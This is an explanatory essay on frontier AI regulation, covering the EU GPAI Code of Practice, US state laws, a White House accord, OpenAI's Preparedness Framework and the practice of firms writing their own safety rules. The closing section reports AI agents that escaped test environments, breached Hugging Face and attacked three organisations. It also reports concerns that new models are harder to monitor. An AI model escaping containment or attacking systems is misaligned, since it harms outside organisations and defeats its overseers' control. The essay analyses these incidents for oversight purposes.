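The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how providers should interpret this commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and interprets the text through its wording, context and purpose. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

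Suppose the result, 24 tasks out of 40, arrives a week before a launch. The head of product owns the risk but also wants to launch on time. The chief risk officer has less to gain from the launch, because under the Code's model they can't also run research or product development. But the Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so if the two disagree, the chief executive or the board decides.

The AI Office could use a checklist to confirm that the firm has filled these posts and given them staff, money and computing power. It would be harder to confirm that a risk officer has the power to delay a launch. The anonymous surveys that the Code suggests as part of a healthy risk culture would offer some evidence, since they ask whether staff feel able to raise concerns. A record of launches that the risk officer delayed and objections that executives overruled would be better evidence.

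### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
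| What the firm publishes | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Its framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Its framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required |
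| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $300 million, while a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue. The state laws therefore rely more on public disclosure, and California's requires more of it than the EU, where developers give the full framework only to the AI Office.

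Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit against a firm's own framework can check whether the firm ran the tests it promised, but not whether it promised enough.

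The only federal framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the firms will have to choose their auditors before they know what standards to meet. A firm that misses either date breaks a promise to the White House, but the accord itself doesn't make that an offence.

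### What a regulator could check in one framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

| Commitment | What a regulator could check | What it would have to take on trust |
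|---|---|---|
| A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Whether OpenAI ran a study, with how many people, and what they achieved | How much help is "meaningful" |
| One sign of Critical self-improvement is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Dates and training records | Which improvement counts as a generation |
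| An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards before leadership decides | Minutes, and any advice that leadership rejected | How freely the members spoke |
| OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Whether it announced the change publicly | Its judgement that overall risk did not meaningfully increase |

The self-improvement threshold is the most precise. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the limit is four weeks, and an inspector with the training records could do the calculation. But OpenAI could stay below the threshold by classifying a four-week advance as half a generation.

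The clause about competitors is the most contentious. Its defenders can argue that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available to everyone. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told the Code's signatories to use such "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code itself seems stricter, because it lets a provider proceed only if the provider finds its own model's risks acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness doesn't make those risks acceptable.

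### Firms that write the rule they are judged by

In all these systems, the firm largely writes the rule that a regulator or auditor will hold it to. Critics object that this rewards modest promises. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. One developer might promise never to release a model without specified safeguards if it solves half of a published set of hacking tasks, while another might promise "appropriate safeguards for highly capable models". An inspector could show with a single test that the first had broken its promise, but could hardly ever prove that the second had, so the more careful firm takes on more legal risk.

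California also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to cross one of its own thresholds can therefore change the threshold first.

Written safety commitments help people outside a company hold it to account. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy usually risked only embarrassment, but now it can be fined. Outsiders can also compare firms. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares leading companies' commitments and practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template framework based mainly on the Code. Gaps are easier to see if firms use the same headings, though a template also makes it easy to fill a document with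 standard phrases.

Comparisons between providers have legal force in the EU because the Code repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art". If one provider finds a better way to test for cyberattack risks, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't use it, and a provider will find it harder to defend a vague framework once a competitor has written a precise one.

AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, rightly adds that naming an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. A public threshold is better than an unspoken one, but comparing firms' thresholds shows only which firm is strictest. If every developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, none will look lax by comparison, so somebody outside the industry has to decide whether 1% is too much.

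Outsiders also need the capacity to check what firms report. Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe, before the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

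### Agents that left their test environments

The EU's first hard case began in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It first used them later that month, when it sent leading developers questions about safety, security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't escape. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office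 found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Rules in force since 10 August, which the Future of Life Institute has put online as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine.

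The Code sets requirements that the Commission can check. Signatories must isolate models to reduce the risk that they escape with their own parameters, report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and reassess their framework if an incident suggests that a model's risks aren't acceptable. The November questions about changed practices relate to the last requirement. An investigator can compare the two versions of a framework to see what the firm changed.

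The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, reads this as exempting work done before any deployment, public or internal, though it is less certain about internal use of general-purpose models. Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

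The exemption sensibly lets researchers experiment without meeting the rules for a finished product. But it fits badly with the Code, which asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. Testing can also be one of the most dangerous stages. To learn what a model can do, evaluators need versions with as few safeguards as possible, and they may give those versions tools and access that no customer would get. An agent that fails in testing can break into another company's computers, whereas a hiring tool that fails in testing harms nobody because no real applicant has used it.

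Even if the exemption covers the incidents, it doesn't cover the later sale of the models. A signatory that puts such a model on the EU market must consider information about serious incidents in its risk assessment and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission could question that explanation without deciding whether the original test was research.
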